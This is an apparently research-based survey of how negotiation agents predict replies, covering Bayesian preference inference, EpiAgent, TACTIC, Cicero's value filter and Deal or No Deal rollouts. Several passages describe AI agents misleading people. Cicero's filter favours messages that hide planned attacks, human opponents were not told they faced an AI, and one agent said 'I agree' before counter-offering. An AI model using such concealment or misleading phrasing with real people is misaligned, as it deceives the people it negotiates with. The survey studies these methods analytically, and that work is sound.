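The biggest obstacle to using piKL in other negotiations is that it requires knowing what each action is worth to the recipient. In Diplomacy, everyone can see the board and estimate who benefits from a move. But a seller who asks for 55 doesn't know whether the buyer can pay up to 63 and would gain 8, or can pay only 54 and would have to refuse.

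### Inferring preferences from offers and words

A sender can estimate a recipient's hidden preferences by Bayesian inference. It starts with a list of hypotheses about what the recipient wants and gives each a probability. After every observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the likelihood, which is how probable the observation would be if that hypothesis were true. Then it rescales the results to add up to one.

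Older systems estimated parties' preferences from their offers alone. In *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) also used what the parties say. In their test, six parties negotiate five issues about a sports facility over 24 rounds. Each party has a private score for every option on every issue, and its payoff from a deal is the sum of its scores for the options agreed on. A hypothesis about a party's preferences consists of a weight for each issue and a ranking of that issue's options.

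To get a likelihood from an offer, Konishi and colleagues assume that parties begin by asking for a lot and concede over time. This gives a target payoff for each round. A hypothesis gets a high likelihood if, under it, the offer would give the party roughly its target payoff.

For words, a language model first reduces each statement to a target and a stance. The target is an issue, an option, or a comparison between two of either, and the stance is an attitude such as "prefer" or "oppose". The method then applies Luce's choice axiom, by which the probability of picking an item equals its share of the total weight. The likelihood of a party saying that issue $x$ matters, under hypothesis $k$, is

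$$P(\text{"}x\text{ matters"} \mid k) = \frac{w_x^{(k)}}{\sum_{m} w_m^{(k)}}$$

where $w_m^{(k)}$ is the weight of issue $m$ under that hypothesis.

Two hypotheses about a party might start out equally likely. Under the first, cost has a weight of 0.6 and the other four issues have 0.1 each. Under the second, all five have 0.2. If the party says that cost is important, and that statement has a likelihood of 0.6 under the first hypothesis and 0.2 under the second, the first rises from 50% to 75%. If the party's offer in the same round has a likelihood of 0.3 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the second, the first then falls to 64%.

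Multiplying the two likelihoods is valid only if a party's words and offers are independent given the hypothesis, and often they aren't. A party that says cost is vital and then proposes the cheapest option may be making the same point twice. If the prior odds are even and each observation favours the first hypothesis by three to one, the method gives that hypothesis a probability of 90%. The correct figure would be 75% if the offer added no new information.

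### What the words added

Konishi and colleagues ran 500 negotiations per method, using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Of the 720 possible deals, only 3 were acceptable to all six parties, and only 21 to at least five including the two with a veto. These are the results when every party estimated the preferences of the others, with a version that made no explicit estimates for comparison:

| Method | All six agreed | At least five agreed |
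| --- | --- | --- |
| No explicit estimates | 37% | 76% |
| Language model estimates the scores directly | 32% | 69% |
| Bayesian, from offers only | 56% | 92% |
| Bayesian, from offers and words | 62% | 89% |

Most of the improvement came from Bayesian updating. Updating on offers alone raised full agreement from 37% to 56%. Updating on words as well raised it by another six points but lowered the looser measure of agreement by three. With 500 runs each, a six-point gap would occur by chance about one time in twenty. When only the party leading the negotiation made estimates, words made almost no difference to full agreement (46% against 45%).

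Using words as well as offers reduced the mean squared error of the leader's estimates of the other parties' scores from 189 to 159, but more than four fifths of that improvement came from the estimates for the environmental party. For the mayor, adding words raised the error from 112 to 159. The language model's direct estimates had an average error of 163, almost as low as the best method's, but led to full agreement only about half as often, so a response model's average error is a poor guide to its usefulness.

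The method assumes that statements are broadly truthful, as Konishi and colleagues acknowledge. This is a big assumption in bargaining, where a party can exaggerate how much it cares about an issue and then demand something valuable for giving way on it. Konishi and colleagues suggest adding a reliability parameter that would give a party's words less weight when they don't fit its offers. In the example above, if the sender thought the statement had only an even chance of being sincere, and that an insincere party would name an issue at random, the probability of the first hypothesis would rise to 67% instead of 75%. Even 67% is too high, because a party that lies for advantage doesn't choose its lies at random.

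The estimates also don't predict how a party will respond. Whether it accepts a deal depends on its reservation value as well as its preferences, and the method doesn't infer reservation values. The test measured agreement rates, so it doesn't show how much the estimates would add to a self-interested sender's own payoff.

### Training beliefs on the next reply

Konishi and colleagues specified by hand how preferences lead to offers and sentences. *EpiAgent*, a paper from October 2026, instead trains a language model to form beliefs about hidden information from the conversation. At each turn, the model first writes down a belief. In the bargaining game, this belief contains the opponent's type (patient, balanced or urgent), estimates of the opponent's target price and reservation value, and a sentence or two about the opponent's strategy. The model then chooses its offer and message with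 that belief in its context.

During training nobody tells the model whether its belief was right. Instead, the reward for a belief is the log probability of what happens next:

$$r = \ln P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, \hat{z})$$

Here $h_t$ is the history and the agent's own private information, $a_t$ is the action the agent has just taken, $\hat{z}$ is its belief about the opponent, and $o_{t+1}$ is what it observes next, usually the reply. The model assigns a probability to the reply that actually came, rather than writing out the most likely one. It averages over the length of the reply so that long replies don't count against a belief.

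Suppose a seller asks for 55 and the buyer accepts at once. If the words of that reply have a typical probability of 0.30 given the belief "urgent" and 0.20 given "patient", the rewards are −1.20 and −1.61. Training therefore makes the model more likely to write "urgent" in similar situations.

The researchers used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, to play both sides. They alternated between training beliefs for ten rounds and actions for ten, for about 120 rounds in total. The bargaining scenarios came from Craigslist data that He and colleagues collected. A party's reward was 0 for no deal or for a deal at its reservation value, and 1 for a deal at its target.

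Averaged over five opponents, the trained agent earned 0.321 as seller and 0.092 as buyer. An agent with the same kind of bargaining training but no belief stage earned 0.248 and 0.041. A third version, which wrote down beliefs but was trained only in how to act on them, earned 0.204 as seller, less than the agent with no belief stage. For a model this small, guessing the opponent's type before acting may lower earnings unless training has improved the guesses.

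Belief accuracy, measured as the share of guesses that matched the opponent's true type, rose from the start of training to the middle and again by the end. To test whether these beliefs affected the agent's play, the researchers replaced them with either a random type, fixed for the whole negotiation, or the true type, and had the trained agent bargain with the same untrained opponent.

| Belief supplied to the agent | Reward as buyer | Reward as seller |
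| --- | --- | --- |
| Random type | 0.009 | 0.406 |
| The agent's own belief | 0.160 | 0.429 |
| True type | 0.197 | 0.506 |

When the agent was the buyer, using its own beliefs gave it about 80% of what it could have gained from knowing the truth. When it was the seller, the figure was 23%, and the gain over random beliefs (0.023) was smaller than the standard deviation the paper gives for that pairing (0.031). So the evidence that learned beliefs help is good for the buyer role but weak for the seller role.

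This experiment is more informative than a comparison of two separately trained agents, because only the belief changes. But every opponent in the study ran on the same base model, Qwen, and had one of the same three types, whereas human buyers are more varied and write differently. During training, the model that estimated the probability of a reply also wrote the reply, so it was bound to be a good predictor.

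Two different beliefs can also predict the same reply equally well. A buyer who can't pay more than 54 and a patient buyer who could pay 63 will both turn down 55 at first. The reward can't separate the two beliefs at that point, even though the seller should offer a lower price to the first buyer and hold firm with the second.

### A profile based on conduct

An agent can also ignore what the recipient says about itself and track how the recipient behaves. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates six countries that negotiate over tariffs and shares of trade for five years. Its agent, TACTIC, keeps a short profile of each counterpart with ratings for trust, predictability and tendency to concede. Fixed rules update the ratings based on whether the counterpart signs, how its demands change between turns, and what happens after an agreement takes effect. If a country signs a deal and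 the promised goods don't arrive, its reliability rating falls even if its messages were friendly.

TACTIC is therefore less vulnerable to insincere statements than a method that assumes agents are mostly truthful. It also considers more of the response than whether it is a yes or no. In the same simulation, an agent that relied on prompting alone got a "yes" in 75% of its negotiations but averaged only 57.1 out of 100 on an index of economic health, because the agreed terms could be invalid, undeliverable or of little value. TACTIC averaged 68.8 on the same index.

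The profile's main limitation is that it doesn't estimate how likely each reply to a particular message is. TACTIC uses it to avoid packages that the counterpart probably won't accept or can't deliver. Two drafts with identical terms would fit the profile equally well, even if one was polite and the other insulting. The reliability rating also doesn't distinguish dishonesty from bad luck. When orders exceed an exporter's capacity, the simulation rations the goods, and the exporter's rating falls even if it negotiated in good faith. This may not matter when deciding whom to buy from, but it makes the rating a poor basis for judging whether a country's next statement is true.

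Kong and colleagues added TACTIC's parts one at a time, and the opponent profile raised the index from 55.3 to 59.0. They caution that a part's effect may depend on the order in which the parts are added, so the profile on its own could raise the index by more or less than 3.7 points.

### Choosing a response model

| Response model | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
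| Imitation | Records of human negotiations | Probability of each action | A phrase goes with success but doesn't cause it |
| piKL | An imitation model and the value of each action | Probability of each action | The recipient's payoffs are unknown |
| Bayesian inference | Offers and stated preferences | Probability of each set of preferences | Parties lie, or words repeat what offers already show |
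| EpiAgent's beliefs | The conversation so far | A written guess at type and price limits | Recipients differ from the training partner |
| TACTIC's profile | Signatures, concessions and deliveries | Ratings of the counterpart | The wording of a message matters |

Only imitation and piKL directly give the probabilities that the expected-payoff formula needs. The other three methods describe the recipient, so the sender still has to work out how such a recipient would respond to each draft. A designer can combine the methods. For example, when a seller bargains with a stranger, a Bayesian estimate of the buyer's budget could supply the values that piKL lacks. A designer can also prompt a general language model with records of past episodes, as Liu and colleagues do.

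### Testing on messages that the sender sent

One can test a response model by comparing its predictions with real replies from negotiations outside its training data. One useful check is calibration. Recipients should have accepted about 70% of the offers to which the model gave a 70% chance of acceptance. Another is the average log probability the model gave to the actual replies, which is also EpiAgent's training reward. This measure penalizes confident mistakes. A model scores −4.6 if it gave the actual reply a probability of 1%, and −0.7 if it gave it 50%.

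A model can be well calibrated and still be useless for choosing messages. Suppose the seller with three drafts has records in which each message appears equally often. Buyers accepted 40%, 70% and 95% of the offers made with the three messages, or 68% overall, so a model that predicts 68% for every message is perfectly calibrated. Under this model, "60 is my lowest" has an expected gain of 11.6, by far the highest of the three. But buyers accept it only 40% of the time, so a seller who always sends it earns an average of 6.80, less than the 7.28 from choosing at random.

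Checking calibration separately for each message would expose this fault, but the records often contain too few examples of some messages. A seller who has always written "I can do 55" has no evidence about the other two drafts. Two response models could both give that message a 70% chance, while one gives "60 is my lowest" 40% and the other gives it 55%. The models score the same on the recorded replies, so the records can't show which is right. Yet the seller would switch to the higher price only under the second model, where doing so raises the expected gain from 8.40 to 9.35.

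### Testing on messages that the sender didn't send

More varied records can still be misleading. If sellers say "60 is my lowest" mainly to buyers who already seem eager, the message will have a high acceptance rate even if it persuades no one, just as "thanks for the support!" goes with support without causing it. Testing whether a response model ranks alternative messages correctly requires sending those messages.

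Testing how well a model ranks drafts is easy when the recipient is a program. The tester can save the negotiation, send each draft many times from the saved point and compare the average results with the model's ranking. Konishi and colleagues, Kong and colleagues and the EpiAgent researchers all ran their negotiations between programs, but they reported agreement rates, economic results, rewards and the accuracy of estimates, none of which measures how well a model ranks drafts. A ranking that is correct for a simulated recipient may also be wrong for a person.

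A sender can't replay a negotiation with a person to try a different message, but it can choose among its drafts at random in a small share of negotiations. Eager buyers are then no more likely than others to receive a particular message, so a difference in replies between large groups reflects the messages. The natural experiment that Backus and colleagues used on eBay measured the effect of being able to write at all, but a sender needs to compare one message with another.

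Randomising reduces the expected gain only slightly. If the seller chooses a message at random in one negotiation out of ten, the expected gain per negotiation falls from 8.40 to 8.29. The larger problem is the number of negotiations needed. "60 is my lowest" becomes the best message at an acceptance rate of 49.4%. If its true rate is 40%, the seller has to send it about 110 times to distinguish the two rates by two standard errors. With one random choice in ten, spread over three drafts, that takes roughly 3,300 negotiations. Language models also rarely write the same sentence twice, so in practice the designer has to group drafts by price or by type of move. The test can then rank those groups but not the wordings within them.

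## Cicero's value filter in seven-player Diplomacy

Cicero writes every message from an intent that includes the action it plans to play that turn. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, this maximises Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate. But it works badly when Cicero plans to attack the recipient. In the Stanford lecture *Strategic Games*, one of Cicero's designers described a message from early testing in which Cicero, playing England, told France of its hostile intentions and added, "You must be wiped from the board. Please provide a croissant."

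Bakhtin and colleagues call this problem information leakage. They compare Diplomacy to rock-paper-scissors, where a player who honestly announces "rock" loses. A leak can be much subtler than the croissant message. For example, France may defend Brest just because England asks whether it will be empty this turn.

Hostile intents are also difficult for the language model because its training data contains few honest messages paired with them. People who plan an attack rarely say so. This lack of examples may be why the croissant message reads so strangely.

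The language model receives Cicero's true intent even when Cicero plans an attack, and the value filter rejects drafts that would lower Cicero's expected payoff too much. In practice, the filter favours drafts that don't mention the attack. Giving the model a false, friendly intent would also hide the attack, but Cicero would then be lying by design. People disagree about whether an agent that uses the filter to withhold its plans is still honest.

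### How Cicero scores a draft

The supplement by Bakhtin and colleagues gives the procedure:

1. Cicero draws eight drafts from its language model, all with the same intent.
2. It appends one of them to the conversation, as if it had already sent it.
3. The imitation model takes in the longer conversation and produces a new anchor policy.
4. Cicero reruns piKL, which adjusts the anchor for the players' interests, and gets a new prediction of the recipient's orders.
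5. It calculates how well its own planned action would do against that prediction.

Cicero does this for all eight drafts. In symbols, the score of a draft $m$ is

$$S(m) = \sum_{b} \pi(b \mid h, m)\, Q(a^{*}, b)$$

where $a^{*}$ is Cicero's planned action, $b$ is an action the recipient might take, and $\pi(b \mid h, m)$ is the probability of $b$ according to piKL, given the history $h$ and the draft. $Q(a^{*}, b)$ is the share of the final score that Cicero can expect if the two players take those actions. It comes from a network that takes in the board but none of the conversation. So this is the general expected-payoff formula with one simplification, which is that the value of an outcome no longer depends on the message that led to it.

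The score accounts for leaks because piKL predicts both players' policies together, starting from what the conversation suggests each will do. If a draft mentions an attack, piKL starts from a prediction in which Cicero is more likely to attack. Defending then becomes more valuable to the recipient, so piKL predicts that the recipient will defend.

For example, suppose Cicero plays England and plans to land an army in Brest. The landing is worth 0.22 of the final score if France leaves Brest open and 0.13 if France defends it. After a draft about Germany, piKL gives France a 30% chance of defending, and after a draft that mentions Brest, 85%. The first draft scores 0.193 and the second about 0.144. (These numbers are invented, but a gap of this size would be very large by the filter's standards.)

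### The rule for rejecting drafts

The filter acts only if the highest and lowest of the eight scores differ by at least 0.007, or by a factor of at least 1.1. The maximum score in a game is 1, and the average is 1/7, or about 0.143. When the filter acts, Cicero drops the three lowest-scoring drafts and picks one of the other five at random. Bakhtin and colleagues set the thresholds so that the filter would act about 15% of the time, because they didn't want it to reject messages over meaningless differences.

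The scoring rule shows how much 0.007 is worth. Each player's share of the score is proportional to the square of the number of supply centres it holds. If six players hold five of the 34 centres each and the seventh holds four, a player with five gets 25/166 of the score, or 0.151. If that player takes one centre from another player with five, it gets 36/168, or 0.214. A centre at the end of the game is therefore worth about 0.064 in this example, so 0.007 is equivalent to a change of 11 percentage points in the chance of gaining one.

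The factor of 1.1 matters for weak positions. If the worst draft scores less than 0.07, a 10% difference is smaller than 0.007, so the filter acts on smaller gaps. For a player expecting only 0.03 of the score, a gap of 0.003 is enough. This seems sensible, since a player close to elimination has few points to lose but may depend completely on one neighbour's goodwill.

Suppose now that Cicero wants support for a move. Its planned action is worth 0.20 with the support and 0.12 without it. If the recipient gives support with probability 0.6 after one draft and 0.5 after another, the drafts score

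$$0.6 \times 0.20 + 0.4 \times 0.12 = 0.168$$

$$0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.12 = 0.160$$

The filter acts because the gap is 0.008, even though the ratio is only 1.05. At these stakes, it acts only if the predicted chance of support differs by at least 8.75 percentage points between the best and worst drafts.

Suppose these two are the best and worst of eight drafts whose chances of support are 0.60, 0.59, 0.58, 0.57, 0.55, 0.53, 0.52 and 0.50. Choosing randomly among all eight has an expected value of 0.1644. Removing the bottom three raises this to 0.1662, and always sending the top draft would raise it to 0.1680. If the scores are right, the filter therefore achieves about half the gain of always sending the top draft. Bakhtin and colleagues deliberately gave up the other half because they wanted to prevent the worst blunders without restricting the dialogue too much.

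### When most of the drafts are bad

The filter ranks drafts against each other and has no minimum score. Suppose some of the eight drafts reveal an attack and these always score lowest.

| Drafts that reveal the attack | Chance of sending one, no filter | Chance of sending one, with filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 0% |
| 4 | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 75% | 60% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |

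In the last row, all the drafts are about equally harmful, so the gap may be too small for the filter to act. If each draft independently has a 20% chance of revealing the attack, the filter cuts the chance of sending such a draft from 20% to about 1.4%. If each has a 50% chance, the filter only cuts the chance to about 24%. Assuming independence is optimistic, because Cicero writes all eight drafts from the same hostile intent.

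An obvious improvement would be to score silence as a ninth option. Cicero already has a prediction for the conversation as it stands, so this would take almost no extra computation. The Stanford lecture describes the aim as sending either nothing or something blander, but the published rule always leaves five drafts to choose from. A separate model decides whether to write to a player, without taking the intent into account. Cicero also tries to message every player at the start of each turn in the first two game years, including the players it is about to attack.

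### What the score assumes about the recipient

Bakhtin and colleagues point out that, under their scoring method, messages can affect the outcome only by changing what the recipient is expected to do, which limits the damage from false correlations in the human data. In their example of such a correlation, the imitation model put a 94% probability on England convoying an army to Norway. After Russia wrote, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!", the model gave an 85% probability to a convoy to Belgium, although England had not agreed to one.

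Cicero's planning does not completely eliminate the weakness, despite the claim in the supplement's caption to this example. False thanks can still change piKL's prediction for a recipient who is nearly indifferent.

The other feature is that Cicero fixes its planned action and evaluates it against a recipient who doesn't know the plan and has to guess it from the board and the conversation. Without this assumption, the filter couldn't detect leaks. If the calculation let France respond to the actual plan to land in Brest, France would defend with the same high probability after every draft, and all eight drafts, including the croissant message, would get the same score.

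But fixing the planned action makes the method undervalue messages that might open up new plans, such as questions and tentative proposals. Suppose a draft might persuade France to offer Cicero something so good that Cicero should call off the landing in Brest. Cicero would plan again as soon as France replied and could take the better option, but the draft's score excludes that benefit because it is calculated as if Cicero will land regardless.

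### Predicting six players from private conversations

The value of Cicero's plan depends on what all seven players do. Running piKL for everyone at once would treat every private conversation as common knowledge. In the supplement's example, Cicero plays Italy and discusses a move to Venice with Austria. France doesn't know about that conversation, so the calculation shouldn't let France adjust its orders in response.

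Cicero therefore makes a separate prediction for each of the other six players, using only the messages it has exchanged with that player. In each round of the calculation, piKL picks an action for Cicero and one for the other player. Given those two actions, a model that needs less compute and ignores dialogue generates orders for the remaining five. Cicero then simulates the turn and estimates the final scores from the resulting position.

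The value filter uses the same two-player calculation. A message to France can change France's predicted orders, but it can change Germany's only to the extent that Germany's orders tend to correlate with France's. If France passes a leaked plan on to Germany, the score doesn't include the resulting damage.

Predicting each of the other six players separately also misses the deals they make with each other. For instance, Germany may have agreed to support a French move to Ruhr or Munich, and Cicero doesn't know which. If it treated the two players as independent, it would often predict that Germany supports a move that France doesn't make.

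To correct for this, Cicero draws 1,000 combinations of actions from the six separate predictions and gives each combination $a$ the weight

$$w(a) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(a)}{\prod_{j} \pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(a_j)}$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the dialogue-free model, which Bakhtin and colleagues trained by self-play while keeping it close to human play. The numerator is the probability of the whole combination under this model. The denominator is the probability it would have if the players acted independently. The weight is above one for combinations that players typically coordinate on and below one for mismatched combinations.

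Suppose the dialogue-free model gives France and Germany each an equal chance of going to Ruhr or Munich, but a 90% chance of both going to the same province. Each matching pair of moves then has a weight of 0.45/0.25 = 1.8, and each mismatched pair has a weight of 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. Suppose also that Cicero has concluded from its conversation with France that France will go to Ruhr with probability 0.8, and has learned nothing from Germany.

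| France moves to | Germany supports a move to | Independent | After reweighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruhr | Ruhr | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Ruhr | Munich | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Munich | Ruhr | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Munich | Munich | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The probability that Germany supports a move to Ruhr rises from 0.50 to 0.74, although Germany hasn't mentioned it. This inference only works for the kinds of deals that players often make. Cicero would give a low weight to an unusual secret agreement between France and Germany, and would fail to predict it.

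Cicero then chooses its own action, which becomes the fixed intent that the filter uses. It picks the action that maximizes expected value against the reweighted combinations plus 0.003 times the natural logarithm of the action's probability under the anchor policy. If one action is ten times as likely as another given the conversation, the logarithm term adds about 0.007 to its relative score. So Cicero tends to do what the conversation suggests it will do, unless another action's expected value is higher by more than the difference in this term.

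In the online league where Cicero played people, each message took 10 to 30 seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors. Each recipient had a separate machine, and a new message from one player didn't interrupt work on a message to another. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that messages could therefore be slightly out of date with respect to Cicero's other conversations.

### What experts thought of the filter's choices

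Bakhtin and colleagues tested the filter on 127 scenarios by asking Diplomacy experts to compare a message it had accepted with one it had rejected. When the experts had a preference, they chose the accepted message 62% of the time. This is significantly better than chance, but not by a wide margin. Even if the experts had a preference in all 127 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 54% to 70%.

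The result also applies only when the filter acts. If it acts 15% of the time and rejects three drafts out of eight, it replaces about 5.6% of Cicero's messages, or about seven in a game of 128 messages. An expert with a preference would consider the replacement worse in more than a third of those cases.

Seven messages could still matter a lot if one of them would have announced an attack. But the experts judged the messages without finding out what the recipients would have done, so the test doesn't measure how much payoff the filter saved. The supplement mentions a further qualitative test on scenarios that expert players identified, and the Stanford lecture says the method "worked surprisingly well", but neither gives a figure for the filter's effect on Cicero's results.

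### Forty games against people

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. Its 82 opponents didn't know that one of the players was an AI agent. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

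The ratio of Cicero's average score (25.8%) to its opponents' (12.4%) slightly exaggerates its lead, because the seven scores in a game add up to 100% and a higher score for Cicero lowers its opponents' average. Cicero scored 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%, which is still a very good result. Nine people had a higher average, but six of them had played only one game.

Cicero always used the value filter against people, so these games don't isolate the filter's contribution. The simulated games don't either, because no version of Cicero in them lacked only that filter. The version that lacked all filters and intents did no worse.

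A direct comparison would have needed far more games. Over 280 simulated games against imitation agents, the margin of error on Cicero's average score was 1.7 percentage points. If that is a standard error, individual scores have a standard deviation of about 28 points. With the same spread against people, comparing 40 games with the filter to 40 without would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 13 points, or half of Cicero's total score. A filter that changes seven messages per game is unlikely to have such a large effect.

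The filter also does not account for long-term relationships. Two drafts that lead to the same orders this turn get the same score, even if one would leave an ally feeling cheated.

### How much the conversation contributed

Bakhtin and colleagues also examined how much Cicero gained from talking. They compared the orders it gave in the human games with the orders it would have given at the start of each turn, before anyone had sent a message. They counted coordinated support moves, in which one player supports another's move and the other player makes that move.

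| Source of the orders | Coordinated support moves per game |
| --- | --- |
| Diplodocus-High, a strong agent that ignores dialogue | 1.6 |
| Cicero, before the turn's conversation | 2.1 |
| Cicero, as played | 2.6 |
| Human players | 3.5 |

The conversations added about half a coordinated move per game, a gain of 25%. So Cicero did adapt its orders to what players told each other, but it coordinated less than people did while scoring much better than most of them. This suggests that a good part of its advantage came from something other than coordination.

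In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games with two to four human players each, and copies of Cicero took the remaining places. They recruited the human players from Diplomacy forums and told them beforehand that they would be playing against a computer. A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Since Cicero held 99 of the 168 places, it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good.

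The difference in strength is clearer in the supply centre counts. Averaged over the seven powers, Cicero finished with 6.0 centres and people with 3.3. As Austria, Cicero averaged 7.9 and people 1.0, but as Italy they were nearly equal (4.1 and 3.9). Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero's strategy is superhuman. The designer who gave the Stanford lecture described the 2022 results more cautiously, as a strong level of human performance.

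To measure what communication adds, Wongkamjan and colleagues also had Cicero play 180 games against itself. In each game, only three of the seven copies could send messages. In a third of the games, the three used ordinary language. In another third, only messages about game actions got through. In the rest, the researchers replaced the messages with random ones from old games.

Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres, while the best kind of communication added only 0.2 more than random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). The content of the messages therefore made no detectable difference, although the data are also consistent with an effect of half a centre.

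This result doesn't show how much messages matter against people, because the recipients were copies of Cicero, which give a lot of weight to their own interests and are hard to persuade. Bakhtin and colleagues likewise found that talking more to Cicero had a negligible effect. Also, the baseline was random messages rather than silence. Taking no part in the conversation seems to hurt, even against Ciceros. In the supplement's simulations, an agent that neither sent messages nor took them into account scored 10.5% against six Ciceros, below the equal share of 14.3%.

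### Cicero's power to persuade

The games with people provide better evidence. Before each negotiation period, human players entered the moves they were planning, and the researchers recorded Cicero's intents. They counted a message as persuasive if it suggested an action that the recipient hadn't planned and the recipient then took that action. A program extracted the suggestions. In a check against expert labels, 81% of the cases it identified were real, and it found 72% of all real cases.

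| Sender | Recipient | Successful attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | Human | 21.1% |
| Cicero | Human | 10.9% |
| Human | Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 7.0% |

Both people and Cicero tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages, but people's attempts to persuade other people succeeded about twice as often as Cicero's. In a survey with 42 responses, 52% disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AI players, compared with 31% for other players in general.

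The players' attitude to the machine may explain part of this gap. They knew that some opponents were computers, and by the end of a game they were good at telling which ones (their guesses had an F-score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect). Someone who suspects that a suggestion comes from a program may ignore it, however well it is worded. Players in the 2022 league had not been warned that any opponents were computers, so Cicero may have been more persuasive there.

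Cicero's success rate may also be lower because it proposes actions that the recipient is already fairly likely to take. If the recipient had planned the action anyway, the message can't count as persuasive, though it may have helped confirm the plan.

The persuasion rate misses the most important case for the value filter. When the filter stops Cicero from revealing an attack, the benefit is that the recipient doesn't change its orders, so even a filter that blocked every such leak could leave the rate unchanged. The low rate is better evidence about the draft messages and the plans behind them than about the filter.

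These results make it likely that Cicero won mainly through planning and less through conversation. Nobody has measured how much conversation contributed in games against people. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned to do so by running 5 to 10 more games in which Cicero could send only information about moves. With so few games, only a very large drop in Cicero's win rate would be informative.

### Diplomacy agents since Cicero

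No Diplomacy agent from 2025 or 2026 seems to use Cicero's method of scoring messages. *DipLLM* (2025) trains a language model to choose orders and compares it with Cicero, but in the version of the game without messages. Other recent work prompts general-purpose language models to negotiate and relies on them to judge the value of messages.

*SPIN-Bench* (2025) has the model go through six stages before it sends messages. It recaps the last round and considers whom to trust, analyses the position, sets goals, picks a negotiation strategy, drafts its messages and reviews them. In the review, the model checks whether its negotiation plan is consistent with its overall strategy. It might notice then that a draft gives away an attack, but the check produces no probability or expected score to compare with the recipient's actual response.

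The prompts in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) account for long-term relationships, which Cicero did not. After each round of talks, the model summarises what the players agreed, states whether it intends to keep its own promises, and rates every other power on a five-step scale from "Enemy" to "Ally". It doesn't get the full conversation when it later chooses its orders, so another player's message can influence them only through these notes, much as a message Cicero considers sending can affect the score only through the recipient's predicted policy. Unlike that prediction, the notes carry over to later turns, so a broken promise can still count against the player who made it.

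*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses a language model to label what each message does, such as apologising, sharing personal thoughts or passing on information about a third player. A designer could use labels like these to group drafts by type before testing them on real recipients.

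## Scoring a message by simulating the rest of the negotiation

Cicero predicts the orders for one turn and leaves the rest of the game to a network that evaluates the board. A price negotiation has no board to evaluate. But a language model can write both sides of a conversation, so a sender can continue the negotiation from each draft until it ends and see what it would have earned. A simulated continuation of this kind is a rollout. If the sender runs $K$ rollouts from a message $m$, and rollout $k$ ends with a payoff of $u_k$ for the sender, the message's score is

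$$\hat{S}(m) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k$$

Averaging the payoffs from many simulated rollouts estimates a message's expected payoff without a list of possible replies. If the simulated recipient gives a certain reply 70% of the time, that reply appears in about 70% of the rollouts, so it gets the right weight in the average.

### Dividing books, hats and balls

The method goes back to a Facebook study, *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), in which pairs of people chatted to divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each person had private values for the items, totalling 10 points for the whole set. Every item was worth something to at least one of them and some were worth something to both, so they couldn't both score 10. Once one person declared a deal, each separately entered what they thought they had agreed. If the entries differed, both scored zero.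 They could also give up after 10 turns, in which case both scored zero.

The researchers collected 5,808 of these conversations and trained a small neural network to imitate them. The network learned to predict the words of both speakers, so it could later play the partner in simulations. It gave in too easily when it negotiated. There are few ways to accept an offer and many ways to word a counter-offer, so a model that writes likely text tends to accept even when haggling would get a better deal.

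To correct this, Lewis and colleagues added rollouts:

1. The network writes 10 candidate messages.
2. It continues the conversation five times from each candidate, writing both sides until one of them declares a deal.
3. For each simulated conversation, it predicts the final division and adds up its own points.
4. It multiplies the points by the probability it gives to that division, because parties who enter different deals get nothing.
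5. It averages the five results for each candidate and sends the candidate with the highest average.

Scoring each message therefore takes 50 simulated conversations. The network is given only the sender's own values, so the simulated partner is a typical person from the data, adjusted for what the real partner has said so far.

### Rollouts against a model and against people

The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train a version of the network in simulated negotiations with the imitation model. They tested all the combinations against the imitation model and against people, most of whom didn't seem to realise they were talking to a machine. A negotiation without a deal scored zero.

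| Agent | Score against the imitation model | Deals | Score against people | Deals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Imitation with rollouts | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with rollouts | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Rollouts added 1.9 points to the imitation agent's score against the model but only 0.5 against people. The model was the same network that generated the partner's replies in the rollouts, so those replies were about as realistic as they could be.

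The agent with both kinds of training for payoff did best against the model and slightly worse than plain imitation against people. It averaged 8.0 points in the deals it closed with people, but it closed a deal in only 57% of negotiations. It would have needed to close 65% to match the average of 5.2 points per negotiation that imitation with rollouts achieved. People often walked away with nothing rather than give in to a stubborn opponent, and the simulated partner didn't capture this. The agents tended to repeat the same demand in new words every turn, which worked better against the model than against people.

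The agent also had a habit of opening a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then making a counter-offer, which frustrated real partners. In the human data, messages that begin this way usually come at the end of a conversation, and partners rarely go on bargaining after them. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agent therefore predicted that the phrase would help its offer. This is the same mistake as expecting "thanks for the support!" to produce support, except that rollouts search for phrases that have this effect on the simulated partner.

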